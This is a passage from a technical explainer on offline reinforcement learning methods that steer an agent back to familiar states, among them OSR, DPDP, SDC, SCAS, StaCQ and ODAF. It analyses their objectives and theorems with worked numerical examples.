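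The inverse model therefore estimates which action the drivers probably took, given where they ended up. This can differ from the action most likely to lead there. For example, an action the drivers never took has zero probability, however well it would work.

A neural network can learn the inverse model from the log, with $s$ and $s'$ as inputs and the logged action as the target, so the formula doesn't have to be evaluated directly. Learning an inverse model also avoids predicting whole next states, which Jiang and colleagues consider difficult in complicated environments.

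However, the agent does not know the next state when it has to act. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) notes that an inverse model that needs the actual next observation cannot be used to choose the action that comes before it. A designer can instead give the model a planned next state, or use the model only during training.

### How OSR trains the policy

Out-of-sample State Recovery (OSR), the method of Jiang and colleagues, uses the inverse model only during training.

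1. **Add noise to the states.** For each logged transition $(s,a,r,s')$, OSR creates a disturbed state $\hat s=s+c\,\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is standard Gaussian noise and $c$ is a small constant, between 0.001 and 0.005 in the experiments. The new record $(\hat s,a,r,s')$ keeps the logged action, reward and next state. OSR pools these records with the originals, and $\tilde s$ stands for a state from either group.
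2. **Fit the inverse model.** A network takes $\tilde s$ and $s'$ and outputs the mean and spread of a Gaussian distribution over actions. Its training target is the logged action $a$.
3. **Pull the policy towards the inverse model.** OSR adds a penalty based on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another:

$$L_{\mathrm{SR}}=\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,s')}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(I(\cdot|\tilde s,s')\,\big\|\,\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)\big).$$

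4. **Keep the policy's values high.** The policy minimises $-Q+\lambda L_{\mathrm{SR}}$, with $\lambda=0.5$ in the main experiments. CQL trains the value function on the clean transitions.

The logged next state is the place to which the policy should return from the disturbed one.

The policy is also Gaussian, so the KL divergence has a simple formula. For one action dimension, with means $\mu$ and spreads $\sigma$, it is

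$$\ln\frac{\sigma_\pi}{\sigma_I}+\frac{\sigma_I^2+(\mu_I-\mu_\pi)^2}{2\sigma_\pi^2}-\frac12.$$

If both spreads are 0.1 and the means are 0.2 apart, the penalty is 2. Doubling the policy's spread lowers the penalty to about 0.82, because the policy then gives more probability to the actions the inverse model prefers. The paper prints the ratio inside the logarithm upside down and gives the value term in the policy's loss the wrong sign. These are presumably misprints, since the inverted ratio would let the policy reduce its penalty without limit by choosing actions more and more randomly.

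Minimising this divergence trains the policy to imitate the inverse model by making actions sampled from the inverse model as probable as possible under the policy.

### What Theorem 1 assumes

Let $T_\pi(s'|\hat s)$ be the distribution of next states when the new policy acts from $\hat s$. Theorem 1 states that two problems have the same solution for a disturbed state $\hat s$ close to a logged state $s$:

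$$\min_\pi \mathrm{KL}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_\beta(\cdot|s)}I(a|\hat s,s')\,\Big\|\,\pi(a|\hat s)\Big)\iff\min_\pi \mathrm{KL}\Big(T_\beta(\cdot|s)\,\Big\|\,T_\pi(\cdot|\hat s)\Big).$$

According to the theorem, a policy that imitates the averaged inverse model from a disturbed state also gets as close as it can to the next states that the behaviour policy would have reached from the undisturbed state. The policy would therefore recover in a single step, without a forward model.

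The theorem needs a bounded action space and a policy that gives every action some minimum probability. Jiang and colleagues also assume that $T_\beta(s'|s)$ is positive for every pair of states, so the behaviour policy must have some chance of getting from any state to any other in one step. Few physical systems meet this condition. The last assumption is continuity: the behaviour policy's next-state probabilities change only slightly between $s$ and $\hat s$. From this they infer that

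$$1-\delta\le\frac{T_\beta(s'|s)}{T_\beta(s'|\hat s)}\le1+\delta$$

for a small $\delta$. This inference can fail for rare next states. A probability that rises from 0.001 to 0.011 changes by only 0.01, but it becomes eleven times larger.

Suppose the ratio condition does hold. The policy's target in the disturbed state is then

$$\sum_{s'}T_\beta(s'|s)\,I(a|\hat s,s')=\pi_\beta(a|\hat s)\sum_{s'}T(s'|\hat s,a)\,\frac{T_\beta(s'|s)}{T_\beta(s'|\hat s)}.$$

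The probabilities $T(s'|\hat s,a)$ sum to 1, so the whole sum lies between $1-\delta$ and $1+\delta$, a bound that Jiang and colleagues use elsewhere in their supplement. The target is therefore almost the same as $\pi_\beta(a|\hat s)$, the behaviour policy's choice in the disturbed state. Under the continuity assumption, the behaviour policy reaches nearly the same states from $\hat s$ as from $s$, so copying it is enough to recover. If a disturbance moves the agent too far for this to hold, $\delta$ is large and the theorem guarantees little.

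The proof also does not establish the exact equivalence stated in the theorem, and the equivalence is at best approximate. The proof places the first objective between an upper and a lower bound that have the same minimiser, but the objective itself can have a different one. For example, a curve can lie between $x^2$ and $x^2+1$ and have its lowest point at 0.5. The two problems can also differ when several actions have the same effect, because any of those actions solves the second equally well, while the first requires a specific probability for each.

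### Acting on the values instead

Jiang and colleagues also propose OSR-v, which puts the inverse model into the value function. It replaces CQL's penalty with

$$\mathbb{E}_{(\tilde s,s')}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\tilde s)}Q(\tilde s,a)-\mathbb{E}_{a\sim I(\cdot|\tilde s,s')}Q(\tilde s,a)\Big].$$

Training lowers the value of the policy's current actions and raises the value of the inverse model's actions, in both clean and disturbed states. The policy then maximises $Q$ without a separate KL term or a weight $\lambda$ to tune.

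Theorem 2 connects this penalty to the values of the states that the agent reaches. Under the same continuity assumption, minimising the penalty is approximately equivalent to

$$\min_V\;\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_\pi(\cdot|\hat s)}V(s')-\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim T_\beta(\cdot|s)}V(s').$$

This lowers the values of states that the new policy reaches from $\hat s$ and raises the values of states that the behaviour policy reaches from $s$. A policy that prefers high-value next states should then move towards the logged ones. The two objectives differ by at most $2\delta\sum_a\pi_\beta(a|\hat s)Q(\hat s,a)$. If no reward exceeds 1, this bound is at most $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, or $2\delta$ times the largest possible return.

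*Contextual Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Yao and Tan, 2023) used the same penalty earlier, in a method called C-CQL, and interpreted it a little differently. Its theorem uses the earth-mover distance, which measures how much probability has to move, and how far, to turn one distribution into another. According to the theorem, the trained policy approximately minimises the distance between $T_\beta(\cdot|s)$ and $T_\pi(\cdot|\hat s)$, minus the expected immediate reward. C-CQL should therefore accept a less complete recovery if the reward along the way is high enough. Theorem 2 has no reward term because it varies only the value function and treats the rewards as constants.

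C-CQL uses a conditional variational autoencoder, a generative model that can sample varied actions, whereas OSR uses a Gaussian. The public *OSR* repository contains the code for OSR but lists the code for OSR-v as "coming soon".

Both papers prove that their value penalty becomes the CQL penalty on clean data. The proof is short. Averaging the inverse model over the behaviour policy's next states cancels the denominator in Bayes' rule:

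$$\sum_{s'}T_\beta(s'|s)\,I(a|s,s')=\sum_{s'}\pi_\beta(a|s)\,T(s'|s,a)=\pi_\beta(a|s).$$

Once the next state has been averaged out, only the behaviour policy is left.

### The same cancellation on noised states

A similar cancellation happens on the noised states because of how OSR fits the inverse model, even though OSR is meant to do more than imitate there. Jiang and colleagues do not draw this conclusion, but it follows from the law of total probability.

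Let $p$ denote frequencies in the pooled dataset. OSR trains the inverse model to predict the logged action from $\tilde s$ and $s'$, so an exactly fitted model is $I(a|\tilde s,s')=p(a|\tilde s,s')$. The policy receives $\tilde s$ but not $s'$. For a given $\tilde s$, the policy with the lowest average KL divergence is the average of the inverse model's outputs over the next states recorded with it:

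$$\pi(a|\tilde s)=\sum_{s'}p(s'|\tilde s)\,p(a|\tilde s,s')=p(a|\tilde s).$$

The right-hand side is the distribution of logged actions among the records with state $\tilde s$. It contains no information about how to return to the data, and it is the same target as in behaviour cloning on noised states, where the policy learns to repeat the logged action from a slightly altered state.

The supplement by Jiang and colleagues supports applying this result to their implementation of OSR. In the theory, OSR averages the inverse model over next states and then calculates one KL divergence, while the code calculates a divergence for each recorded next state and averages those. The supplement shows that the two losses differ only by terms that do not depend on the policy, so they have the same solution. That solution averages over the next states that follow a particular original state $s$. Because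 the policy does not receive $s$, its best response also averages over every logged state that noise could have moved to $\tilde s$. The sum above includes both averages.

If the inverse model correctly predicts the mean and variance of the logged action for each $\tilde s$ and $s'$, the best Gaussian policy has the same mean and variance as the logged actions for $\tilde s$, even if those actions do not follow a Gaussian distribution.

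OSR's full loss also includes $Q$, so the trained policy is not a pure clone. The cancellation applies only to the part of the loss meant to produce recovery. It also turns OSR-v's penalty into the CQL penalty applied to noised states with copied actions.

Jiang and colleagues describe the inverse model as behaviour cloning that accounts for the consequences of actions. If the model fits exactly, however, the consequences average out. Real networks do not fit exactly, so the two methods can differ somewhat. In the supplement's ablation on three datasets, OSR scored 3 to 4 normalised points above CQL combined with cloning on noised states. Imperfect fitting, differences in optimisation or chance could explain a gap of that size.

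*On the Capability Separation Between World-Model Policy Learning and Imitated World-Action Models* (2026) considers imitation in general and examines whether adding an observed future changes the action that cloning aims for, even without fitting error. It distinguishes predicting the future to reproduce past behaviour from predicting it to compare the consequences of chosen actions. By the derivation above, OSR's recovery term does the former.

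### Recovery on a line

In a small example, an agent moves along a line, and each action is added to its position, so $s'=s+a$. Every logged transition starts at 0, and the logged actions are −0.1, 0 and 0.1 in equal numbers, so the next states are also −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

Suppose noise moves the starting state to 0.3. OSR's noise is much smaller, but a larger shift makes the arithmetic easy to follow. OSR keeps the logged actions and next states.

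| Logged next state | Copied action | Action that leads there from 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.1 | −0.1 | −0.4 |
| 0 | 0 | −0.3 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | −0.2 |
| Average | 0 | −0.3 |

An agent that follows the copied actions from 0.3 lands on 0.2, 0.3 or 0.4 with equal probability. Because these actions average 0, it then moves at random with no tendency to return to the data. To return in one step, it would need an average action of −0.3.

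The fitted inverse model is wrong here as well. In every record, the copied action equals the next state, so the network can fit the data perfectly by outputting the next state and ignoring the current one, although the correct rule is $a=s'-s$.

Bayes' rule does not help either. If the behaviour policy took the same three actions at 0.3, it could reach only 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 in one step. The probability of reaching 0 would then be zero, and the formula would divide zero by zero. Theorem 1 excludes this case by assuming that every next state is reachable.

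A log whose transitions all start at the same point is an extreme case. If the logged positions were spread widely along the line and the noise were only 0.001, the inverse model would learn a rule very close to $a=s'-s$. Given a current state of 0.3 and a target of 0, it would output about −0.3. But OSR's training never pairs that state with that target. The next states recorded with positions near 0.3 are also near 0.3, so the average action is still 0 as long as drivers use the same three actions everywhere.

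An accurate inverse model can therefore be useful if something else chooses the target. Jiang and colleagues pushed a simulated running robot off course and let the inverse model control it, with the corresponding states of an expert's recorded run as targets. The robot recovered. This is one illustrated run, but it tests the inverse model in the role that suits it best.

Another option is to fit the inverse model only to clean transitions, then give it a disturbed state and the logged next state. If it had learned $a=s'-s$, it would output the correct −0.3 in the example. The policy could then learn a real recovery action, but the inverse model would have to extrapolate to produce it. C-CQL may have worked this way, since Jiang and colleagues start it with an inverse model already trained on the behaviour policy's dataset. OSR's algorithm, by contrast, explicitly trains the inverse model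 on the pooled data.

### Recovering or staying behaviour-consistent

The recovery action of −0.3 does not appear in the log, where the largest action in either direction is 0.1. Larger actions work the same way as small ones on this simple line, but a real cart may skid if the driver turns the wheel three times as far as anyone in the log did. The value estimate for such an action is also pure extrapolation, and a penalty like CQL's is designed to lower such estimates. Recovering immediately therefore conflicts with staying close to logged behaviour.

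Several small steps can reduce the conflict. Three actions of −0.1 take the agent from 0.3 to 0.2, 0.1 and then 0, and the log contains actions of that size. These actions are still not strictly behaviour-consistent, because the log does not show what the behaviour policy would do at 0.3 or 0.2. But they require less extrapolation from the dynamics model than a single large action does.

The KL objective in Theorem 1 cannot identify this route. It compares the next states from 0.3 with the three logged next states, −0.1, 0 and 0.1. No action of a logged size reaches any of them in one step, so the divergence is infinite for all three actions, and a step towards the data scores no better than a step away. Earth-mover distance does rank the actions, with a value of 0.2 after an action of −0.1, 0.3 after staying put and 0.4 after an action of 0.1. But using such a distance directly requires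 a forward model to predict where each action leads from 0.3.

Cloning alone can teach a policy to recover if the log contains corrections. Suppose the logged positions are −0.1, 0 and 0.1, and the drivers always return to the middle with $a=-s$. A linear policy fitted to this log learns to steer back, and at position 0.3 it would extrapolate to an action of −0.3.

Adding noise to the positions while copying their actions weakens the learned correction. With noise of 0.001, the fitted policy still outputs almost exactly −0.3 at 0.3. With noise of 0.1, it outputs only about −0.17, because the same correction is paired with positions that need different ones. This may partly explain why OSR tolerates so little noise. In the supplement's sensitivity tests, its score on one Hopper dataset fell from 112.9 to 17.1 when the noise rose from 0.001 to 0.01.

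### Misread positions and real displacements

Copying the logged action is correct when the disturbance is a measurement error. If a faulty sensor reports 0.3 while the agent is really at 0, the agent should act as it would at 0, and cloning on noised states teaches it to do this for small errors. But if the agent has really been pushed to 0.3, the same action leaves it off course. A policy that receives only the reading 0.3 cannot distinguish the two cases.

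In one paper, Jiang and colleagues tested C-CQL with noisy observations, like those from a faulty sensor. In the other, they say they tested OSR and OSR-v by making the robot take 5, 10 or 20 random actions, which imitates a push. But when C-CQL is matched with OSR-v, the two papers' tables have identical scores in 22 of 27 places. Which disturbance produced those scores is therefore unclear, and they cannot show whether the inverse model helps after a real displacement.

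### When several actions lead to the same state

So far, exactly one action has connected each pair of states on the line. In other problems, several actions can often connect the same two states. For example, a robot ends up facing the same way whether it turns 180 degrees left or right. If the log contains both turns equally often, an inverse model trained to minimise squared error outputs their average, which is a turn of zero degrees.

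*Towards Generalisable Imitation Learning Through Conditioned Transition Estimation and Online Behaviour Alignment* (2026) points out that imitation methods of this type assume that different state-action pairs always lead to different next states. OSR's Gaussian inverse model has this problem too. It can represent uncertainty with a wide spread, but its only peak is still at zero. *Physical AI* concludes that an inverse model needs either an output distribution with several peaks or an explicit rule for choosing among compatible actions.

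*DPDP* (An and Zhou, 2026) has a planner that proposes a future state $g$ and an inverse model that chooses an action to reach it. The inverse model is a diffusion model, which produces an action by starting with random noise and removing the noise in steps. It can represent the left and right turns as separate peaks in the distribution of actions and sample one of them.

To choose among the compatible actions, An and Zhou start from the same application of Bayes' rule as OSR. The inverse model's distribution $p_I(a|s,g)$ is proportional to $T(g|s,a)\,p_B(a|s)$, where $p_B$ is the behaviour policy learned from the data. Among the actions that reach $g$ equally well, it favours the ones that were common in the log, even if others lead to higher returns. An and Zhou therefore replace $p_B$ with $p_Q$, a policy trained to prefer actions with high Q-values:

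$$p^*(a|s,g)\propto p_I(a|s,g)\left(\frac{p_Q(a|s)}{p_B(a|s)}\right)^{\eta}.$$

The inverse model is unchanged at $\eta=0$, and the replacement is complete at $\eta=1$. In the junction example, the inverse model gave hard braking a probability of 43%. If the value-trained policy chooses hard braking 60% of the time and the drivers chose it 20% of the time, this probability rises to 65% at $\eta=0.5$ and 82% at $\eta=1$.

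One network supplies both $p_I$ and $p_B$. An and Zhou hide the future state in some training examples, so the network learns to predict actions with and without a target. Dividing $p_I$ by $p_B$ removes the effect of how often the drivers chose each action, and the result is proportional to the probability that the action leads to $g$. This makes the ratio better suited to recovery than $p_I$ alone.

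An and Zhou implement the formula in two ways. DPDP-inf leaves the trained networks unchanged and combines their noise predictions as the agent acts. The combined prediction does not exactly match the intended distribution at each noise level, so they add a correction step at every level except the last. DPDP-ft fine-tunes the inverse model in advance, treating actions from $p_Q$ as preferred and actions from $p_B$ as dispreferred. It runs faster but needs another stage of training.

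The table gives average normalised scores over five random seeds. "Base planner" uses the diffusion inverse model without the value-trained policy, and "value policy" acts without a plan.

| Tasks | Value policy | Base planner | DPDP-inf | DPDP-ft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (four datasets) | 81.4 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 85.7 |
| Maze2D (three datasets) | 158.2 | 159.5 | 168.9 | 167.4 |
| Locomotion (nine datasets) | 88.8 | 83.4 | 84.5 | 84.3 |

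The combination beats both of its parts on the mazes, where the agent has to plan a route, but the value policy alone does better on locomotion. The AntMaze gain for DPDP-ft comes largely from one dataset, where the score rose by 13.3 points. Scores on the other three rose by an average of 1.6 points.

The base planner already had a diffusion inverse model, so these gains come from changing which actions are preferred. They do not measure the advantage of an action distribution with several peaks over one with a single peak.

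In an ablation, An and Zhou tried a simpler way to include value, which was to sample several actions from the inverse model and take the one with the highest Q-value. This improved locomotion scores but helped only modestly on Maze2D, where both versions of DPDP did better on every layout. Sampling more actions also makes the agent more likely to pick one whose value is overestimated. An and Zhou also varied the strength of the value preference, but even full replacement added at most one or two points per task on locomotion. One correction step per noise level helped on all three groups of tasks, but more steps reduced the AntMaze scores and slowed the agent down.

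An and Zhou designed DPDP to carry out plans. It assumes that the behaviour policy has some chance of reaching the target state, and that $p_Q$ and $p_B$ cover roughly the same actions. If the agent on the line has been pushed to 0.3 and the planner proposes 0, neither policy has examples of the −0.3 action needed to get there. The planner would have to propose 0.2 first, and even then the networks would be extrapolating, because the data contain no transitions starting at 0.3.

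## What other ways are there to steer an agent back to familiar states?

State recovery can use a forward dynamics model instead of an inverse one. The policy is then trained to choose actions that the model predicts will lead to familiar states. Methods differ in which familiar states they target and in whether they allow unlogged actions that lead there.

### Matching predicted next states

An agent can be outside the data from its first step. Zhang, Shao and colleagues (2022) give the example of HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, in *State Deviation Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Its starting state has 17 dimensions, each drawn at random between −0.1 and 0.1, and a D4RL dataset of a million transitions contains about 1,000 starts. Cutting each range in half divides the possible starting states into $2^{17}=131{,}072$ boxes, so more than 99% of the boxes contain no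 logged start.

Their method, State Deviation Correction (SDC), trains the policy to return from such states as follows.

1. Add noise to a logged state $s$ to get $\hat s$, as OSR does.
2. Let the policy choose an action at $\hat s$, and predict the next state with a forward model $M$, an ensemble of neural networks.
3. Generate the next states that the behaviour policy would have reached from the clean state $s$. A transition model $U$, which takes a state but no action, supplies these.
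4. Adjust the policy so that the predictions from $M$ move closer to those from $U$, while both models stay fixed.

The policy then solves

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}\,Q(s,a)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathrm{MMD}\big(M(\cdot|\hat s,\pi(\cdot|\hat s)),\,U(\cdot|s)\big)\le\eta,$$

with $\eta=0.05$. MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures the distance between two sets of samples with a kernel $k$, which equals 1 for identical states and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Its square is the average of $k$ within one set, plus the average within the other, minus twice the average between them. SDC draws four samples from each model. During training, the weight on the distance rises while it exceeds $\eta$ and falls otherwise.

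The example of the agent on the line, pushed from 0 to 0.3, shows what this distance adds. The table uses a Gaussian kernel of width 0.2 to compare the agent's predicted next states with the logged next states of −0.1, 0 and 0.1.

| Action at 0.3 | Predicted next state | Squared MMD |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.4 | 1.52 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 1.15 |
| −0.1 | 0.2 | 0.65 |
| −0.3 | 0 | 0.02 |

Unlike the KL divergence, MMD ranks all four actions correctly, but only with a suitable kernel. At a kernel width of 0.02, the first three actions all score 1.33, so the policy gets almost no signal about which direction to move in.

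The low score for −0.3 depends on the forward model, whose training data contains no action that large. Zhang and colleagues limit the risk of a wrong prediction by predicting only one step ahead, and the small noise keeps $\hat s$ near the data.

SDC also needs CQL to train its value function, because the MMD constraint alone does not correct overestimated action values. Another weakness is that the policy must reproduce the behaviour policy's next states, whether they were good or bad. In their paper on C-CQL, Jiang and colleagues call this too conservative, because it sends the agent back to the data even when the noised state offers a reward.

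### Returning to the better familiar states

If most of a log comes from poor drivers, its typical states are poor ones for a cart to return to. Mao and colleagues' method, SCAS (OOD State Correction and OOD Action Suppression), therefore weights the target states by their value.

Let $N(s'|s)$ be the distribution of logged next states after $s$. SCAS looks for a distribution $p$ that has high-value next states but stays close to $N$:

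$$\max_p\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim p}V(s')-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,N).$$

The solution takes one step. Define $Z(s)=\sum_{s'}e^{\alpha V(s')}N(s'|s)$ and

$$N^*(s'|s)=\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}N(s'|s)}{Z(s)}.$$

Combining both terms of the objective in one logarithm gives $\ln Z(s)-\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,N^*)$. The first term does not depend on $p$, and the KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when $p=N^*$. The best $p$ is therefore $N^*$.

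Suppose a logged state has two possible next states with values 1 and 2. The table gives the share of the target that goes to the better one.

| $\alpha$ | Better state follows half the time in the log | Better state follows one time in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 10% |
| 1 | 73% | 23% |
| 2 | 88% | 45% |
| 5 | 99% | 94% |

At $\alpha=0$, the target of SCAS is the logged distribution of next states, as in SDC. A larger $\alpha$ can make a rare but valuable next state the main target, but a next state that never followed $s$ in the log still has zero probability, however valuable it is. Only the product $\alpha V$ matters, so multiplying every reward by ten has the same effect as multiplying $\alpha$ by ten.

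The policy then has to reach these states from the noised state, which means minimising $\mathrm{KL}\big(N^*(\cdot|s)\,\|\,M(\cdot|\hat s,\pi(\cdot|\hat s))\big)$. Only the part containing $M$ depends on the policy, so this is the same as maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_{(s,s')\sim\mathcal{D}}\,\mathbb{E}_{\hat s}\left[\frac{e^{\alpha V(s')}}{Z(s)}\ln M(s'|\hat s,\pi(\cdot|\hat s))\right].$$

The logged next states are samples from $N$, so SCAS does not need SDC's transition model. Mao and colleagues also replace $Z(s)$, which is hard to estimate, with $e^{\alpha V(s)}$. This changes how much each logged state counts in training but not the target at each state. The weight on a transition becomes $e^{\alpha(V(s')-V(s))}$. With $\alpha=1$, a transition that raises the value by 1 gets a weight of 2.72, and one that lowers it by 1 gets 0.37.

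Mao and colleagues use a deterministic policy, which keeps the objective exact but can make the policy aim between good next states that lie far apart. If $M$ is a Gaussian of fixed width, $\ln M$ is a negative squared distance plus a constant, and the best predicted next state is the weighted average of the logged ones. Suppose a tree stands at 0 and drivers pass it at −1 or +1 equally often. If the two states have equal values, the average is 0 and the policy aims at the tree. If the values are 1 at −1 and 2 at +1, the average moves to 0.46 at $\alpha=1$ and to 0.99 at $\alpha=5$. When the values differ, a large $\alpha$ therefore favours the better state and also keeps the policy from aiming between the two.

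### Why SCAS also discourages unlogged actions

At the bend in the cart example, an overestimated Q-value made swerving look better than braking. SDC and OSR use CQL to handle such errors. SCAS has no separate component for this, but its recovery term partly guards against these errors when the state has no noise.

Every logged transition from the bend ends on the road. If the policy swerves, the forward model $M$ predicts a next state on the verge and assigns the logged next state a very low probability. The term then pulls the policy back towards braking, regardless of the Q-value for swerving.

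Mao and colleagues prove a version of this for problems with separate states and actions. With deterministic dynamics, the term without noise reaches its maximum at

$$\pi^*(a|s)=\frac{e^{\alpha V(M(s,a))}\,\pi_\beta(a|s)}{Z(s)},$$

where $M(s,a)$ is the state that action $a$ leads to. An action with zero probability under the behaviour policy keeps zero probability. They extend the result to random dynamics, where the best policy also stays within the support of the behaviour policy.

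The result covers only the recovery term. The trained policy also maximises $Q$, so a large enough overestimate of $Q$ can still outweigh that term. The proofs also use the dynamics observed in the log, which don't cover unlogged actions, whereas a neural network makes predictions for those too. If an unlogged action leads to the same next state as braking, an accurate network gives both actions the same score, and SCAS does not discourage the unlogged one. SCAS discourages unlogged actions only to the extent that they lead to unlogged states.

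Jiang, Jiang and Tan (2025) object in *Variational OOD State Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning* that SCAS depends on its forward model to predict the next state accurately, which is a particular disadvantage when the environment is random.

### Unlogged actions with familiar results

Suppose the log contains two trips, and F lies next to B, but no driver ever turned from B to F.

```
A --> B --> C --> D    reward 1 on reaching D
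      :
      :  (nobody has made this turn)
      :
E --> F --> G --> H    reward 10 on reaching H
```

A cart at B has three possible actions.

| Action at B | In the log at B? | Leads to | Is that state in the log? | Action constraint | Outcome constraint |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight on | Yes | C | Yes | Allows | Allows |
| Turn right | No | F | Yes | Forbids | Allows |
| Turn left | No | A ditch | No | Forbids | Forbids |

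With $\gamma=0.9$ and no other rewards, going straight on from B is worth 0.9. Turning right is worth $0.9^2\times10=8.1$, because it stitches the start of one trip to the end of the other. An action constraint blocks the turn because it is new, whereas an outcome constraint allows it because F is familiar, and still keeps the cart out of the ditch.

Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Non-Expert Demonstrations*, define the two constraints as sets of allowed policies:

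$$\Pi_{\text{action}}=\{\pi:\operatorname{supp}\pi(\cdot|s)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}\pi_\beta(\cdot|s)\ \text{for all }s\},$$

$$\Pi_{\text{outcome}}=\{\pi:\operatorname{supp}P(\cdot|s,\pi)\subseteq\operatorname{supp}d^{\pi_\beta}\ \text{for all }s\in\mathcal{D}\}.$$

Here $\operatorname{supp}$ is the support, $P(\cdot|s,\pi)$ is the distribution of next states under the new policy, and $d^{\pi_\beta}$ is the distribution of states that the behaviour policy visits. In logged states, the outcome constraint is the looser of the two. If the behaviour policy sometimes takes an action in a state it visits, it also sometimes reaches the states that follow, so an allowed action cannot lead outside the support of $d^{\pi_\beta}$.

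SDC and SCAS evaluate actions by the states they lead to, but they would also discourage the right turn. Their target at B is the distribution of next states logged after B, which contains only C. The value weight in SCAS doesn't help because it multiplies F's probability, which is zero. Jiang and colleagues raise this objection to SDC and OSR, arguing that copying the log's transitions can hinder stitching when the behaviour policy is poor.

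### Finding out which states are reachable

To use the right turn, a learner has to know that it leads from B to F, but the data contains no record of this. The method in *State-Constrained Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Hepburn, Jin and Montana, 2024) is built around whether one state is reachable from another, meaning that some single action leads there.

Their algorithm estimates values for pairs of states. $Q(s,s')$ is the return from moving to $s'$ and acting well afterwards, and the update target is

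$$r(s,s')+\gamma\max_{s''}Q(s',s''),$$

where $s''$ ranges over all logged states reachable from $s'$. In the example, $Q(G,H)=10$, $Q(F,G)=9$ and $Q(B,F)=8.1$, while $Q(B,C)$ is only 0.9.

Hepburn and colleagues prove that, in deterministic environments, this never produces a worse policy than batch-constrained Q-learning, the tabular counterpart of BCQ that considers only logged state-action pairs. It also needs less coverage to find the best policy overall, because the log must contain every state but not every action in every state. With 10 states and 4 actions, that means at least 10 records instead of 40. The proofs assume reachability is known.

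In a 10-by-10 maze with four logged trips, batch-constrained learning reaches the goal from 11 of the 57 logged cells, no better than behaviour cloning, while the state-constrained version reaches it from all 57. The comparison favours the state-constrained version, because its designers built in the fact that neighbouring cells are reachable.

A robot has no such rule, so StaCQ, the deep-learning version, estimates reachability with two models trained on the log. An inverse model $I$ proposes an action that should lead from $s$ to $\hat s'$, and a forward model $f$ predicts where that action goes. StaCQ treats $\hat s'$ as reachable if the prediction lands close enough in every dimension:

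$$\|f(s,I(s,\hat s'))-\hat s'\|_\infty\le\epsilon.$$

On the line, suppose the inverse model can only output actions between −0.1 and 0.1. For a move from 0 to 0.5, it outputs 0.1. The forward model then predicts that the agent will land at 0.1, which is 0.4 short of the target, so the target counts as unreachable.

The check catches a bad action only when the two models disagree. If a fence stood between B and F and no driver had hit it, the inverse model could propose a right turn and the forward model could predict that the turn leads to F, because right turns worked everywhere else in the log. The turn would pass the check, and the cart would hit the fence.

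StaCQ's policy minimises

$$-\lambda\,Q\big(s,f(s,\pi(s))\big)+\big(f(s,\pi(s))-\hat s'\big)^2,$$

where $\hat s'$ is the reachable logged state with the highest value. (The paper prints a plus sign before $\lambda$, presumably a misprint, since its text says that the policy maximises $Q$.) The formula resembles TD3+BC, but it compares next states instead of actions, and the target can be any reachable logged state, including one that never followed $s$. StaCQ also learns a reward model for pairs of states that never occurred together, unless the reward is already known.

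All of StaCQ's training starts from logged states, and in its theory a state outside the log ends the episode. StaCQ can therefore keep an agent among familiar states, but its loss doesn't teach the agent how to return after being pushed out of them.

### Avoiding outcomes with uncertain values

The method of Jiang and colleagues, Outcome-Driven Action Flexibility (ODAF), does start from disturbed states. It doesn't choose a target state at all. Instead, it penalises next states about which an ensemble of Q-networks disagrees:

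$$\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\hat s\text{ near }s}\mathbb{E}_{s'\sim P(\cdot|\hat s,\pi)}\,U(s')\Big].$$

$U(s')$ is proportional to the standard deviation of the ensemble's Q-values at $s'$ for the action the policy would take there. Three networks that output 9.8, 10 and 10.2 have a standard deviation of 0.16, while outputs of 4, 10 and 16 give 4.9. Because of the maximum, training uses the worst disturbance within a small distance of $s$, whereas SDC and SCAS use random noise.

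A theorem connects this penalty to the outcome constraint. Assume that $U$ is at least $U_{\min}>0$ for every state outside the data. Since $U$ is never negative, its average must be at least $U_{\min}$ times the probability of leaving the data, which gives

$$\Pr(s'\text{ outside the data})\le\frac{\mathbb{E}[U(s')]}{U_{\min}}.$$

If $U_{\min}=2$ and the average uncertainty is 0.1, the policy leaves the data on at most 5% of steps. But the assumption is strong, because networks trained on the same log can agree by chance on a state that none of them has seen. In that case $U_{\min}$ is close to zero and the bound is useless.

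The trained system is also stricter than $\Pi_{\text{outcome}}$. ODAF runs on top of SAC-N, which scores each action by the lowest Q-value in the ensemble. This lowers the value of an unlogged action when the networks disagree about it, even if the action leads somewhere familiar. ODAF's penalty also discourages the step before that action. If the policy would turn right at B, the networks may disagree about that turn, which raises $U(B)$ and penalises moving from A to B. The policy can still turn right, but only if the networks generalise well enough to agree on the turn's value.

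A second theorem, which bounds the error in the learned values, assumes that $P(s'|s,\pi)/d^{\pi_\beta}(s')$ is below 1 for every next state. No policy can meet this condition, because both distributions sum to 1 and one cannot be smaller than the other everywhere. Support for ODAF therefore has to come from its experiments and the first theorem.

### Seeking outcomes with high data density

Density-Aware Safety Perception (DASP), the method of Jiang, Jiang and Tan, replaces disagreement with data density. From a noised state $\hat s$, the policy should maximise

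$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\pi(\cdot|\hat s),\;s'\sim P(\cdot|\hat s,a)}\ln d^{\pi_\beta}(s').$$

An agent moved by noise can return to a different part of the data from the one it left. If a push sends a cart most of the way to another lane that drivers also used, the nearest dense region may be the new lane. SDC would instead train the cart to reproduce the next states of the old lane.

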